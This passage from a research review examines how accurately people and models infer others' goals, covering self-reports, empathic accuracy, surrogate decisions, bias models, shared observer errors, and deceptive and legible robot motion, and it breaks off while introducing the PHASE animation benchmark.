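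The paper also describes a business case in which 12 executives at Seagate Software each named, on average, 36% of the 39 objectives on their combined list. This is weaker evidence, because an objective named by one executive counts as an omission for everyone who didn't name it. The executives agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted, but this doesn't quite show that each of them wanted everything on it.

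A similar doubt applies to the students. A student who ticks "alumni support" on a list may be remembering an objective she had or adopting one that sounds sensible. The studies show that people endorse such objectives, but not that the objectives influenced anyone's choice of school. If an actor endorses an objective but never acted on it, her behaviour contains no evidence of it, and it would be unfair to mark a goal-inference model down for missing it.

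Some prompts carry less risk of suggesting objectives to people because they don't name any specific objective. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) traced the omissions to people not thinking broadly enough about the range of objectives, or deeply enough within it. They found that people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw category names, or when the researchers challenged them to do better and warned that important objectives were missing.

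Asking the actor to accept or correct a proposed goal has the same strength as the master list, because recognising a goal is easier than recalling it. Molinaro and colleagues recommend this method for AI systems that help with office work. They argue that self-reported goals are an "imperfect reference", since people's objectives may be incomplete, still changing, or clear only on reflection. An evaluation therefore has to allow for uncertainty in the target as well as in the system's answer. They suggest that a system should present its inferred goals as candidates for people to revise, and that the revisions would show how good the inferences were. Their paper reports no experiment of its own.

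A proposal can also change the goal it is supposed to check. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which AI systems influenced what people asked for, sometimes without their noticing. Choice-blindness experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues suggest that people may even accept a plainly false proposal. In the first of these, *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), participants chose between two photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the one they had turned down. Many didn't notice and went on to explain why they had preferred it. So an actor who accepts a proposed goal gives weaker evidence of her true goal than one who rejects it and names another. A researcher could find out how much weaker by occasionally proposing a very unlikely goal and counting how often people accept it.

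### One action, several goals

A man comes off a difficult phone call and reaches for a cup. He is trying to pick up the cup, make tea and calm down, all at once. If the record says only "make tea", a model that answers "calm down" gets no credit for a true answer, and a model that answers "make tea" gets full credit without detecting that he is upset. The difference would matter if there were no tea left, because a helper who knew why he wanted it might suggest a walk instead of going to the shop for more.

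Bond and colleagues distinguish means objectives, which people pursue for the sake of something else, from fundamental objectives, which they pursue for their own sake. Increasing knowledge is a means objective for a student who wants to earn more, and a fundamental objective for one who simply likes knowing things. A record that gives "increase my knowledge" as the goal of both is true but omits why each student wants it.

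Having goals at several levels also complicates scoring. The posterior described earlier assumes that only one goal on the list is true, so the probabilities sum to 1, but the man can be both reaching for the cup and making tea. If both goals are on the list, a model that correctly identifies both can give each a probability of at most 0.5 if it treats them equally. Its Brier score is then 0.5 whichever goal is recorded. Asking a separate question at each level, with mutually exclusive answers such as making tea or making coffee, avoids this problem. Free-text answers are also hard to score. In the wearable benchmark, one model proposed looking up the rent of a two-bedroom home when the scripted goal was to look up rents in the area, and a grader has to decide how much the extra detail should count.

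Molinaro and colleagues would record goals as a network. Each goal would link to the broader goals that explain why the person is pursuing it and to the smaller ones that show how. They would also record whether the person stated the goal or the system inferred it, whether it is in progress, completed or abandoned, and how it has changed over time.

The history is necessary because goals change during action. Suppose the man finds the tea tin empty and pours himself a glass of water. The label "make tea" was true for the first minute and false after that, while "calm down" was true throughout. A single label for the whole recording can't express this change, so each label needs a start and an end time. To find out when the goal changed, though, someone would have to keep asking him what he was trying to do, which he might not welcome while trying to calm down.

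## How often do people read others' goals correctly?

Psychologists have tested observers against most of the labels described above, and accuracy varies widely. Meta's raters picked the scripted goal 93% of the time, while people trying to tell lies from true statements perform at about chance level. Accuracy depends on what observers judge, what they see and how many answers they choose from, so no single percentage describes how well people read others' goals.

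### Intentions in motion

Baker and colleagues' aliens had no goals of their own, but people controlled the moving shapes in *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone* (Barrett, Todd and colleagues, 2005). Pairs of players in Berlin sat in separate rooms, and each player steered an arrowhead around an otherwise empty screen. The experimenters gave each pair one of six intentions to act out: chasing, fighting, courting, following, guarding or playing. Twelve other German adults then watched 40-second clips and chose among the six intentions. They were right 75% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from random guessing.

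Observers did best on chasing (88%) and worst on guarding (63%), which they often mistook for playing. Some answers were also more reliable than others. "Courting" was correct 41 times out of 46, but "playing" was correct only 31 times out of 56.

In a simpler version, observers watched 20-second clips and chose between two intentions for each. Forty German adults scored 80%. Twenty-three adults from the Shuar, a people who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, scored 79% with almost no experience of using computers. German four-year-olds scored 64%, and three-year-olds did no better than chance.

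A score of 80% with two options is not better than 75% with six. If observers either recognise the intention or guess evenly among k options, and a share p of their answers is right, then the share they recognise is

(p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

This gives 0.70 for the six-option task and 0.60 for the two-option task. The figures are rough, because real observers don't simply know or guess and the clips differed in length. Still, a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many options there were and how similar they were.

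The experimenters also told the players to move in a way that outsiders could easily categorise, and paid both players whenever a judge in a third room chose correctly. From 40 recordings of each intention, they then kept the four that judges had identified best. In an earlier version, with explicit instructions on how to move and no payments, observers scored only 49%.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have been communicating with their judges, perhaps through conventions that Germans share. The Shuar result makes purely German conventions an unlikely explanation. But we can't infer from it how well observers read people who don't want to be understood, such as a man trying to hide that he is following someone home.

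Across cultures, too, success varies with what people are trying to recognise. *Emotions and intentions are understood from biological motion across remote cultures* tested the Kreung, a people of Cambodia, with displays that showed a moving Western body only as points of light. The Kreung participants recognised anger, fear, happiness, sadness and pride more often than chance, but not love.

### Faces, smiles and lies

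Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, used a wide range of tests to find out whether imagining another person's point of view makes people more accurate. Their control groups received no particular advice, so their results show how much ordinary performance varies from test to test. For tests they ran more than once, the table gives the range of the control groups' averages.

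| What people judged | Random guessing | Score | What made an answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in a face | 25% | 76–82% | The emotion the picture was meant to express |
| Emotion in a posture | 25% | 69% | The emotion the picture was meant to express |
| State of mind, from the eyes alone | 25% | 66–71% | The word chosen by the test's makers and judges |
| Real or fake smile | 50% | 62–69% | Whether the muscles of a genuine smile moved |
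| Truth or lie | 50% | 49% | Whether the speaker's answer was true |
| A partner's opinions, on a seven-point scale | 14% | 22–25% | The partner's own rating |
| A stranger's opinions, on the same scale | 14% | 16% | The stranger's own rating |

Some of these scores measure agreement with other observers, not accuracy as this report uses the word. The eyes test, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published in its current form in 2001, uses photographs of eyes from magazines. Nobody asked the people in the photographs what they were thinking. The test's makers proposed a word for each picture and kept it if enough judges agreed that it fitted best. Someone who scores 70% has therefore matched the consensus on 70% of the pictures, and anyone who correctly reads a picture that the judges misread loses a point.

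Judgments in the lie test can be checked against a fact, and people fail the test. They aren't much better at detecting lies in general. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) puts average accuracy across a large body of research at 54%. Street, who studies lie detection, argues that people make informed guesses from clues that reveal very little. If liars and honest people behave almost identically, no method of judging clues, human or mechanical, can do well, so low accuracy need not mean that people are bad at weighing evidence.

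### Thoughts during a conversation

The psychologist William Ickes developed a method for testing how well people read others' spontaneous thoughts and feelings. He calls this ability empathic accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* describes it as defined by whether someone correctly infers what another person is thinking or feeling, regardless of how they do it. Two people talk while a camera records them. Each then watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Their partner, or a stranger, watches the same recording up to each of those points and guesses what they wrote.

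Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, filmed students who were trying to persuade each other about the most influential films of the past ten years. They then showed 197 strangers 16 moments from the footage of six students, and two coders scored each guess from 0 to 2. One student had written "BORED!" about one of these moments. A guess that the student was uninterested, bored and uncomfortable earned 2 points, "calm, just listening; no emotion" earned 1, and "kind of interested" earned 0.

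The strangers averaged 6.87 points out of 32, or 21%. Two half-right guesses score as much as one perfect guess, so this is not the share of guesses that were right. The score expected by chance is also unclear. Hall and Schmid Mast compared the scores with zero, but a person who repeated one guess, such as "slightly bored", all 16 times would probably get some points. Scoring each guess against a thought from a different moment would give a fairer baseline.

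The average also covers people who had very different evidence. Some watched the full video, while others heard only the sound, read only a transcript or watched the video without sound. Words helped most, followed by tone of voice and then visual cues. People don't seem to expect this, at least for feelings. In a small survey of 19 adults, 10 said that nonverbal cues express feelings more than thoughts, and only one said so of words. Observers asked to infer feelings apparently paid more attention to visual cues and less to words, which seems to be a shift towards the weaker evidence in an ordinary conversation.

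Knowing the person helps somewhat. Ickes has put typical scores at about 20% for strangers and up to about 35% for close friends and married couples. *Everyday Empathic Accuracy* (Rauers, 2013) used smartphones to test couples during their daily lives. Younger adults judged their partners' feelings better when the partner was present, but older adults did not. Long acquaintance can therefore supply evidence that isn't in the scene, which a test using videos of strangers can't measure.

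### Imagining and asking

In 24 experiments by Eyal and colleagues, imagining another person's point of view did not reliably help people understand that person. In the first 15, which used standard tests with strangers, it made people slightly less accurate overall (a difference of 0.26 standard deviations). In the other nine, often with friends or romantic partners, it brought no reliable improvement. People who imagined another point of view sometimes relied less on their own, but what they imagined was no closer to the truth. When Eyal and colleagues described the tests to 336 people, about two-thirds predicted that imagining the other person's point of view would improve scores.

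Their last experiment compared imagining another person's viewpoint with asking about it. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's viewpoint, and others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

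Those who used whatever method they liked got 4.9 ratings exactly right on average, those who imagined their partner's day got 4.0, and those who asked their partner about every statement got 8.6. An exact match is hard to get because a partner who says "I'd quite like that" could mean 1 or 2 on a scale that runs from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Correlation is a looser measure, and for the three groups it was 0.50, 0.39 and 0.81. Asking about half of the statements improved predictions only for those statements.

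Asking was bound to help, because it gave predictors almost exactly the answers that the researchers would use to score them. The experiment does show that the predictors had lacked information and that they didn't get it by thinking harder. It can't show that the answers were true, so the doubts about self-reports in the previous section still apply.

The predictors also couldn't tell how well they had done. Across all the groups, they believed they had got an average of 13.7 ratings right, when the true average was 6.2. Those who had asked were hardly more confident than those who hadn't. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review by Epley and Eyal, likewise concludes that asking is the most widely effective method and that people seem largely unable to notice when they are using an effective one.

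### Choosing for a patient

When a patient can't make medical decisions, doctors often turn to a relative or to someone the patient has named. This surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, covers 16 studies that tested how well surrogates do this. Patients who could still decide said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them, or when the two had already talked about treatment.

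The couples in the earlier experiment had just discussed the very statements on the test, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with that last finding. A general talk about not wanting to "be kept alive by machines" may leave a daughter unsure whether her father would accept a week on a ventilator. In a randomised trial, *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (2001), Peter Ditto and colleagues had some older patients write down their wishes and discuss them with their surrogates. The surrogates' predictions did not improve, although the discussion made some pairs feel more strongly that the surrogate understood.

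A coin toss is also too low a baseline for that 68%. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who always predicts refusal will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) proposed predicting a patient's choice from what similar people want, and estimated that even a simple rule of this kind would do about as well as surrogates. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) have since proposed a more personal version, in which a language model would learn from the patient's own writings and records.

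All these studies compare surrogates' predictions with what patients say while they are well enough to answer. Doctors want to know what the patient would choose now, in a condition the patient had only imagined when answering. Nobody can check a prediction of that choice directly, so even a surrogate who matched every earlier answer might be choosing wrongly.

### Information that observers don't use

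A low score may mean that the evidence didn't reveal the actor's goal, or that it did and the observers missed it. Cristina Becchio and colleagues have developed a way to distinguish these cases. In *Decoding Intentions from Movement Kinematics* (Cavallo, Koul and colleagues, 2016), people reached for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour. The researchers measured features of each reach, such as wrist height and how far the hand was open. Observers then watched only the reach and judged whether the person was going to drink or pour.

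The method fits two statistical models to the same movements. The first predicts the actor's intention from the features of the movement, and its accuracy shows how much information about the intention those features contain. The second predicts the observer's answer from the same features, which shows which features the observer uses. Cavallo and colleagues found that observers relied on only some of the features that distinguished the two intentions.

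An invented case shows why the second model is needed. Suppose wrist height alone separates drinking from pouring, well enough for an ideal observer to be right 80% of the time. Someone who goes by wrist height can approach 80%. Someone who goes by speed, which doesn't differ between the two actions, will score 50% however carefully they watch, and someone who has the wrist-height rule backwards will score 20%. All three have the same information and respond to the movement systematically.

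Patri, Cavallo and colleagues (2020) produced something like the second case in the laboratory. In *Transient Disruption of the Inferior Parietal Lobule Impairs the Ability to Attribute Intention to Action*, they used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region towards the back of the brain, and observers became worse at judging intentions. The observers' answers still depended on the movements as much as before, but were less well matched to the features that carried information about intention.

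This approach can only measure information in the features researchers recorded, so the movement may contain more than the first model finds. It also assumes that the actor's true intention is the assigned one. Even so, it would help show whether observers in many of the studies above missed available information or had little to use. Zhang and colleagues' Sokoban observers made little use of pauses that did distinguish easy targets from hard ones, whereas people who fail to spot lies may have had few cues to detect.

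### Separating truth from bias

Observers can also be right without reading the actor. Eyal and colleagues mention an experiment by Stephen Hoch (1987) in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had given their own. Spouses tend to have similar tastes, so a person who assumes that everyone shares her tastes will predict her husband's preferences better than a stranger's.

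Tessa West and David Kenny (2011), in *The Truth and Bias Model of Judgment*, offer a way to measure this. Their model treats a judgment as the result of several pulls at once. In a common form it is

J − T̄ = b₀ + t(T − T̄) + b(B − B̄) + error

J is the observer's judgment, T is the truth, and B is something that may bias the judgment, such as the observer's own preference. T̄ and B̄ are the averages of T and B. The truth force, t, measures how strongly judgments follow T once B is taken into account, and the bias force, b, measures how strongly they follow B. The constant b₀ is directional bias, a general tendency to guess too high or too low.

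Take a woman who guesses how keen her husband is on various outings, on a scale from 1 to 7. His average is 4, and so is hers. Let b₀ be 0.5, t be 0.4 and b be 0.3. He rates a concert 2, but she would love to go and rates it 6. Leaving error aside, her guess is

4 + 0.5 + 0.4 × (2 − 4) + 0.3 × (6 − 4) = 4.3

His reluctance lowers the guess by 0.8, while her own enthusiasm raises it by 0.6 and her general optimism by 0.5. If they both rate a museum 2, the same calculation gives 3.1, which is much closer to the truth. The guess is closer because she made the same assumption about him in a case where it was right, not because she read him any better.

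Over many outings, similar tastes make her look more perceptive than she is. If their ratings are equally spread out and correlate at 0.6, her guesses rise by t + 0.6b, or 0.58, for each point on his scale. With the same t and b, they would rise by 0.40 for a stranger whose tastes are unrelated to hers. The correlation between her guesses and his ratings also wouldn't reveal her optimism, because adding 0.5 to every guess leaves it unchanged.

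The equation suits ratings better than a choice between two goals, which would need a version for categories. It also needs measurements of both T and B. If researchers don't ask what the observer would have wanted in the actor's place, they can't tell whether a correct judgment came from insight into the actor or from the observer happening to want the same thing.

### What psychologists have meant by accuracy

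Researchers can use any criterion for T in the model, and psychologists have long disagreed about what T should be. In *The Psychology of Being "Right"*, Arie Kruglanski (1989) distinguished three notions of accuracy: a judgment may match a criterion, other people may agree with it, or it may be useful to the person who makes it. He stressed that a criterion is itself a judgment, made by whoever sets the standard. In Ickes's method, for example, the actor decides what she was feeling, and coders then decide whether "uninterested" means the same as "bored".

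William Swann argued in *Quest for Accuracy in Person Perception* (1984) that people's impressions of others should be judged by how well they serve everyday interactions. By this standard, a waiter who knows that a regular customer will want tea is accurate enough, even if he doesn't know that she drinks it to calm down.

A response can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people should be quick to see chasing where there is none, because failing to notice a predator is so dangerous. If being caught is ten times as bad as running for nothing, it makes sense to run whenever the chance of pursuit is above 1 in 11. Someone who runs when the chance is 1 in 10 is acting sensibly, even though nobody is chasing her nine times in ten. Her judgment isn't accurate just because running was wise, since what she should do is a different question from what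 she should believe.

David Funder argued that judgments of people should be tested against what those people are actually like. In *Errors and Mistakes* (1987), he defined an error as a departure from the answer given by an experimenter's model, and a mistake as being wrong about the real world. A habit that produces errors in the laboratory may prevent mistakes outside it. Baker and colleagues' participants may be an example, since the inference they drew when an alien ignored the gap in the wall would serve them better on a real street than it did when judged by the experimenters' labels.

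Funder's later *On the Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (1995) gives four conditions for an accurate judgment. The person must do something relevant, and the observer must be able to see it, notice it and interpret it correctly. If any condition fails completely, the observer can be right only by luck. Since no single measurement shows what a person is really like, Funder would combine imperfect evidence from what the person says, what acquaintances say and what the person later does. For goals, that would mean checking a self-report against later behaviour, such as whether the woman who said she was heading for the station got on a train.

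On this view, agreement is evidence of accuracy, but its strength depends on why the observers agree. According to Kenny's *A General Model of Consensus and Accuracy in Interpersonal Perception* (1991), observers agree more when they have seen the same behaviour and when they give it the same meaning, whether or not that meaning is correct. If ten friends each saw a man on a different day and all conclude that he is trying to leave his job, their judgments are ten partly independent pieces of evidence. The same conclusion from ten strangers who all watched one short clip of him may be little better evidence than a single stranger's judgment.

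## Why do observers make the same mistakes?

Uncertainty alone can lead a group of strangers to all be wrong about an actor's goal, even if they reason well. When the evidence fits several goals, observers who judge the odds correctly will still misread the actors who have one of the less likely goals. Observers make a systematic error when they share a wrong idea of what actors want or how they behave, as in the earlier example, where they gave goal A a probability of 0.8 but only 3 in 10 actors wanted it.

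Asking more observers won't correct a systematic error, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from one observer to the next. Suppose each observer's answer is the correct probability, plus an error b that everyone shares, plus some noise that is independent of everyone else's and has standard deviation σ. The average of n observers then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

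Suppose the right answer is 0.3 and observers tend towards 0.8, so their shared error, b, is 0.5. If the standard deviation of their individual errors, σ, is 0.2, the expected squared error is 0.29 for one observer, 0.254 for the average of ten and 0.25 for the average of a thousand. Without the shared error, it would fall from 0.04 for one observer to 0.00004 for the average of a thousand.

When observers share a misconception, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single observer. If 101 observers each independently have a 60% chance of picking the right goal, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each observer's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. So when researchers fit a model to the average of many people's ratings, the model learns the shared error more precisely than it could from any one person's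 ratings.

### An actor who doesn't know about the gap

Observers often make the same mistake because they share a wrong belief about what the actor knows. Suppose a woman wants to get to B, and the quickest way is through a gap in a wall. She has never noticed the gap, so she always walks round the end of the wall, which is also the best way to A. Several people watching from a balcony can see the gap and the end of the wall, but not where she goes afterwards.

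The observers assume that she knows about the gap. They expect 90% of people heading for A to go round the wall, but only 10% of people heading for B, so they consider her route nine times as likely if she wants A. If they start with even odds, they become more confident in the wrong goal with each trip, believing A is 9 times as likely as B after one trip, 81 times after two and 729 times after three.

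The observers have treated the three trips as separate pieces of evidence, although all three have the same cause. Suppose they had allowed a 1 in 10 chance that she didn't know about the gap, in which case she would go round 90% of the time whatever her goal. Their odds for A would then be 5 to 1 after the first trip and about 9.9 to 1 after the third, and would never exceed 10 to 1, however often she made the trip. If she then did something 20 times as likely if she wanted B than if she wanted A, they would switch to B, whereas observers at 729 to 1 would still favour A by 36 to 1.

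People can take an actor's ignorance into account, as Baker and colleagues' observers did when the student couldn't see behind the building. But their own knowledge may distort their judgments. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Someone then moves the violin, and adults judge where she will look first when she comes back. Adults who knew that the violin was now in the red container thought Vicki was less likely to look in the blue one than did adults who knew only that it had moved, although her belief was the same in both cases.

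The effect is probably small. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven experiments with large samples and found an effect in the same direction, but estimated it at less than half the original size. They suggest that researchers may need to reconsider how much it matters in everyday life. Vicki's observers were told what she had and hadn't seen, but the people on the balcony haven't been told whether the woman knows about the gap, so their problem is different and perhaps harder.

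### Actors who plan badly

Observers could also go wrong by assuming that actors plan better than they do. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people allow for mistakes when they infer goals. Its model extends the short-sighted planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The simulated actor can make planning mistakes because it looks only a few steps ahead, and it can take actions it didn't intend. It can also temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, like someone who wants to write "fiery" but has "firey" in mind.

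In the first experiment, people watched an agent in a maze with single-use keys and three gems, some behind locked doors. In the second, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The researchers designed 16 animations for each experiment. Some showed efficient behaviour, while others included mistakes such as locking a gem out of reach, dropping a block in the wrong place or misspelling the word. The animations paused at several points, and observers selected the goal or goals that seemed most likely. If they selected two, each counted as 50%.

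In one animation, the agent wants the red gem but wastes a key on the first door, the same mistake as in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' maze. Observers and the full model both inferred the goal as soon as the door opened, even though observers could see that the agent would get stuck. The standard model, which allows for random slips in action but assumes perfect planning, shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, because that was now the only one the agent could reach without a key. In another animation, the agent stacked "paer" when it wanted "pear". Observers and the full model both rated "pear" as more likely, while the standard model gave higher ratings to words such as "reap", which took fewer moves to reach from "paer".

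The full model's correlation with the average judgments was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, higher overall than the correlations for the standard model and for versions of the full model that left out one type of mistake. But in the maze, models that allowed only for mistaken actions did slightly better on animations that contained only mistaken actions, and with the blocks, the standard model did surprisingly well on bad plans, perhaps because the agent had to undo only one or two moves.

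The standard model could fit the maze judgments only by assuming a very erratic agent. It fit best at the most extreme noise setting the researchers tried, where an action that makes the route one step longer is still 88% as likely as the best action. By contrast, human observers seem able to expect an agent to walk fairly directly towards a gem and still forget a key.

So people do not generally assume that others plan perfectly, but the study doesn't show whether they expect the right number of mistakes, because the researchers invented the mistakes. An observer who expects too few will read too much into a real person's detour, and one who expects too many will ignore a meaningful one. The researchers also excluded 2 of 20 people from the first experiment and 5 of 32 from the second, for failing comprehension questions or scoring too few points. Participants earned points by assigning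 probability to the true goal, so excluding low scorers would remove some of the least accurate observers.

When the researchers asked about the last two animations, observers detected a mistake 81% of the time in the maze and 70% with the blocks, and they never reported one that wasn't there. But they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognising the mistake. The researchers leave open which other human weaknesses observers understand, such as choosing a small reward now over a larger one later. If most observers overlook a weakness of that kind, they will make the same mistakes about people who have it.

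### Missing goals and unfamiliar people

An observer may also fail to consider the actor's goal at all. Suppose a walker is posting a letter, but the observer considers only destinations A and B. Her path has a probability of 0.5 if she is posting a letter, 0.02 if she is heading for A, and 0.001 if she is heading for B. With equal priors on A and B, Bayes' rule gives A a posterior probability of about 0.95, because it compares only those two goals. The observer should have realized from the low value of 0.02 that neither goal explained the path well, but the posterior doesn't show this. Multiple-choice tests usually include the true goal among the options, as Alanqary and colleagues' did, so they can't reveal this error.

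Even with the right list of goals, observers can misjudge how common each goal is, or how people with that goal behave. In *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* (Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025), 97 adults in Britain and Japan moved two triangles on a touchscreen to act out interactions, such as one triangle surprising the other. They then interpreted animations that other participants had made. An interpretation counted as right if it matched what the maker had meant to show, which is the actor standard.

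Non-autistic adults in Britain were worse at interpreting animations made by autistic people than animations made by other non-autistic people, as Edey and colleagues had found earlier. Autistic people's lower scores in many older studies may therefore partly reflect a mismatch between makers and observers, because non-autistic experimenters had made all the animations. Researchers had taken those scores as evidence of a deficit in understanding minds. Edey and colleagues found that autistic people made jerkier movements, and observers may interpret a movement by considering what they would mean if they moved that way themselves. If so, observers who all move alike would all misread someone who moves differently.

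Schuster and colleagues found no such difference in Japan. They suggest that tasks of this kind may not transfer well between cultures, and that people in Japan may rely less on movement to express and read mental states. The task in both countries also included animations of simple actions, and performance differed on those too, so the problem may not be specific to reading mental states.

### Actors who mislead

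Some actors know how observers reason and use that knowledge to mislead them. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) describes a convoy taking an important person to one of five places while an assassin's controller tries to work out which. A step is truthful if the observer thinks the real goal is more probable than any other, and deceptive otherwise. A path's last deceptive point is the last step before the observer settles permanently on the real goal.

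Their observer is a simple inverse planner. For each possible goal g, it calculates

d(g) = cost from here to g − cost from the start to g

The lower d(g) is, the more progress the actor has made towards g, and the more probable g is. Suppose the real destination and a decoy are each 10 km from the start, on open ground, and 6 km from each other. Halfway between them, d is 3 − 10 = −7 for both, so the observer can't choose. When the actor is less than 3 km from the real destination, the observer will favour it. In general, this threshold is (c + a − b)/2, where a is the distance from the start to the real destination, b the distance from the start to the decoy, and c the distance between the two destinations. With several decoys, the threshold is the smallest of the values calculated for each decoy.

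The convoy could drive to the decoy and then turn towards its real destination, covering 16 km in total. Masters and Sardina call this simulation, or "showing the false", and it makes the observer believe in the wrong goal. The convoy could instead drive straight to the halfway point and then turn, covering about 12.5 km. This is dissimulation, or "hiding the real", and here the observer considers the decoy and the real destination equally likely until the turn. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) describes later work as having converged on two practical strategies, exaggeration and ambiguity.

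Masters and Sardina tested their methods on 50 problems with maps from video games, each with four possible destinations. The shortest paths had an average length of 216, and paths that went by way of the decoy averaged 375. Their best method removed every truthful step up to the critical distance, so it deceived the observer all the way there, and its paths averaged 249, only 15% longer than the shortest. Even the shortest paths, which nobody had designed to deceive, often left the observer undecided or wrong. Halfway to the critical distance, 40% of them were still deceptive by this definition because the goals lay in similar directions.

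The observer in these tests was a program that considered only the convoy's current position. If the convoy drove to the decoy and kept going, the program would still favour the decoy until the convoy was halfway to the real goal. Masters and Sardina point out that a human would realise the decoy wasn't the goal when the convoy didn't stop there.

In one study from *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), 313 people saw part of a dot's path and guessed which of two goals it was heading for. Exaggerating the movement towards the decoy goal deceived them more than keeping the path ambiguous or switching between goals. The researchers had predicted this, since exaggeration leaves observers "confidently wrong". When the path was ambiguous, a surprising number of people were sure the dot was "clearly" heading for one of the goals, although it was moving straight between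 them.

The researchers then had a robot arm reach towards one bottle before taking another. People who were deceived reasoned that the first movement would have been inefficient if the robot had wanted the other bottle, which is the same inference that works well for honest actors. When the arm changed direction, some explained this away, for example by saying that the robot was adjusting its angle to pick up the first bottle.

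A trick that depends on a shared assumption stops working if observers learn to expect it. If the robot always feints towards the wrong bottle, people can pick the other one. Dragan and colleagues found that exaggeration was no longer the most effective strategy when the robot had to deceive people repeatedly. They proposed that after the first deception the robot should signal its real goal half the time, at random, so that observers can't learn anything from its signals. Masters and Sardina also expected observers to adapt, and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) addresses that problem. But people may not realise there is anything to learn. In one game, 5 of the 12 people the robot misled thought it hadn't done so on purpose.

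### Actors who want to be understood

An actor can use the same knowledge of observers to help them infer its goal. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines motion as legible if it lets an observer infer the right goal quickly and confidently. It models an observer who assigns each goal a probability proportional to exp(−d(g)) times its prior, where d is the same difference in costs as before. A legible robot takes the path that maximizes the probability this observer assigns to the real goal, with more weight on the early part of the movement.

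Legible motion can differ from predictable motion, which is what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal. If two bottles stand close together, the predictable reach for the one on the right is a straight line, but a straight reach for the other bottle starts almost the same way. The legible reach therefore swings out to the right. The robot exaggerated like this because it searched for the path that would best convey its goal, not because the researchers programmed it to exaggerate.

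One experiment compared how quickly and accurately 432 people inferred goals from legible and predictable movements, using videos of a dot, a robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants stopped a video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, compared with about 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was real but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores.

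According to the model, more exaggeration can keep making the goal clearer. But in a second experiment, with usable answers from 297 people, the benefit stopped growing beyond a certain point. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither goal. The model couldn't predict this because its list contained only two goals. This is the reverse of the letter example, because here the robot's goal was on the list and the observers considered one that wasn't. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a robot may depart from the path people expect.

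Observers don't always share the same expectations. Most people expected the dot and the human arm to move in a straight line, but expectations for HERB varied. When the researchers asked five people how HERB would reach for a bottle, all five described different movements, for different reasons. One thought a straight reach would knock over the other bottle, and another thought HERB would grasp the bottle from above. Errors based on such different expectations will partly cancel in an average, and a researcher can at least tell from the disagreement that some observers must be wrong.

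When an actor makes its goal clear, observers identify it correctly, so a model that copies their judgments is also correct. Barrett and colleagues' players made their goals clear because they earned money when a judge recognised their intentions. Tests with such actors can't distinguish a model that has learned what observers think from one that has learned how actors behave. The difference would show only with actors who were confused, secretive or not thinking about an audience.

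An actor who tries to be clear can still fail by misjudging what observers can see. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods assumed an observer who could see every detail of the robot's position, whereas a person watches from one place. A swing to the right that is obvious from above may be hard to notice from the side. People may also look away or arrive late, and Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) study legible motion for observers who can't reliably see the whole path. If something blocks the view during the helpful part of the movement, observers will have to judge from the rest and may all make the same mistake.

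## How do models fare when they are scored both ways?

If observers sometimes share a mistake, the model that best matches their answers may not be the best at finding actors' goals. To check this, researchers have to score several models on the same scenes, once against observers' answers and once against the actors' goals. Few studies do both, and the fullest one uses PHASE, a set of 500 animations. *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the animations and a model called SIMPLE. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared SIMPLE with people and with three other models.

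Each animation shows two agents moving around a space with walls, round objects and a coloured landmark in each corner. The agents differ in size and strength and see only part of the scene. An agent may want to reach a landmark, move an object to one, get close to the other agent, or keep something away from a landmark. There are 36 possible goals. The agents may collaborate, pursue unrelated goals, compete by wanting the same object in different places, or oppose each other, when one agent's goal is to stop the other.

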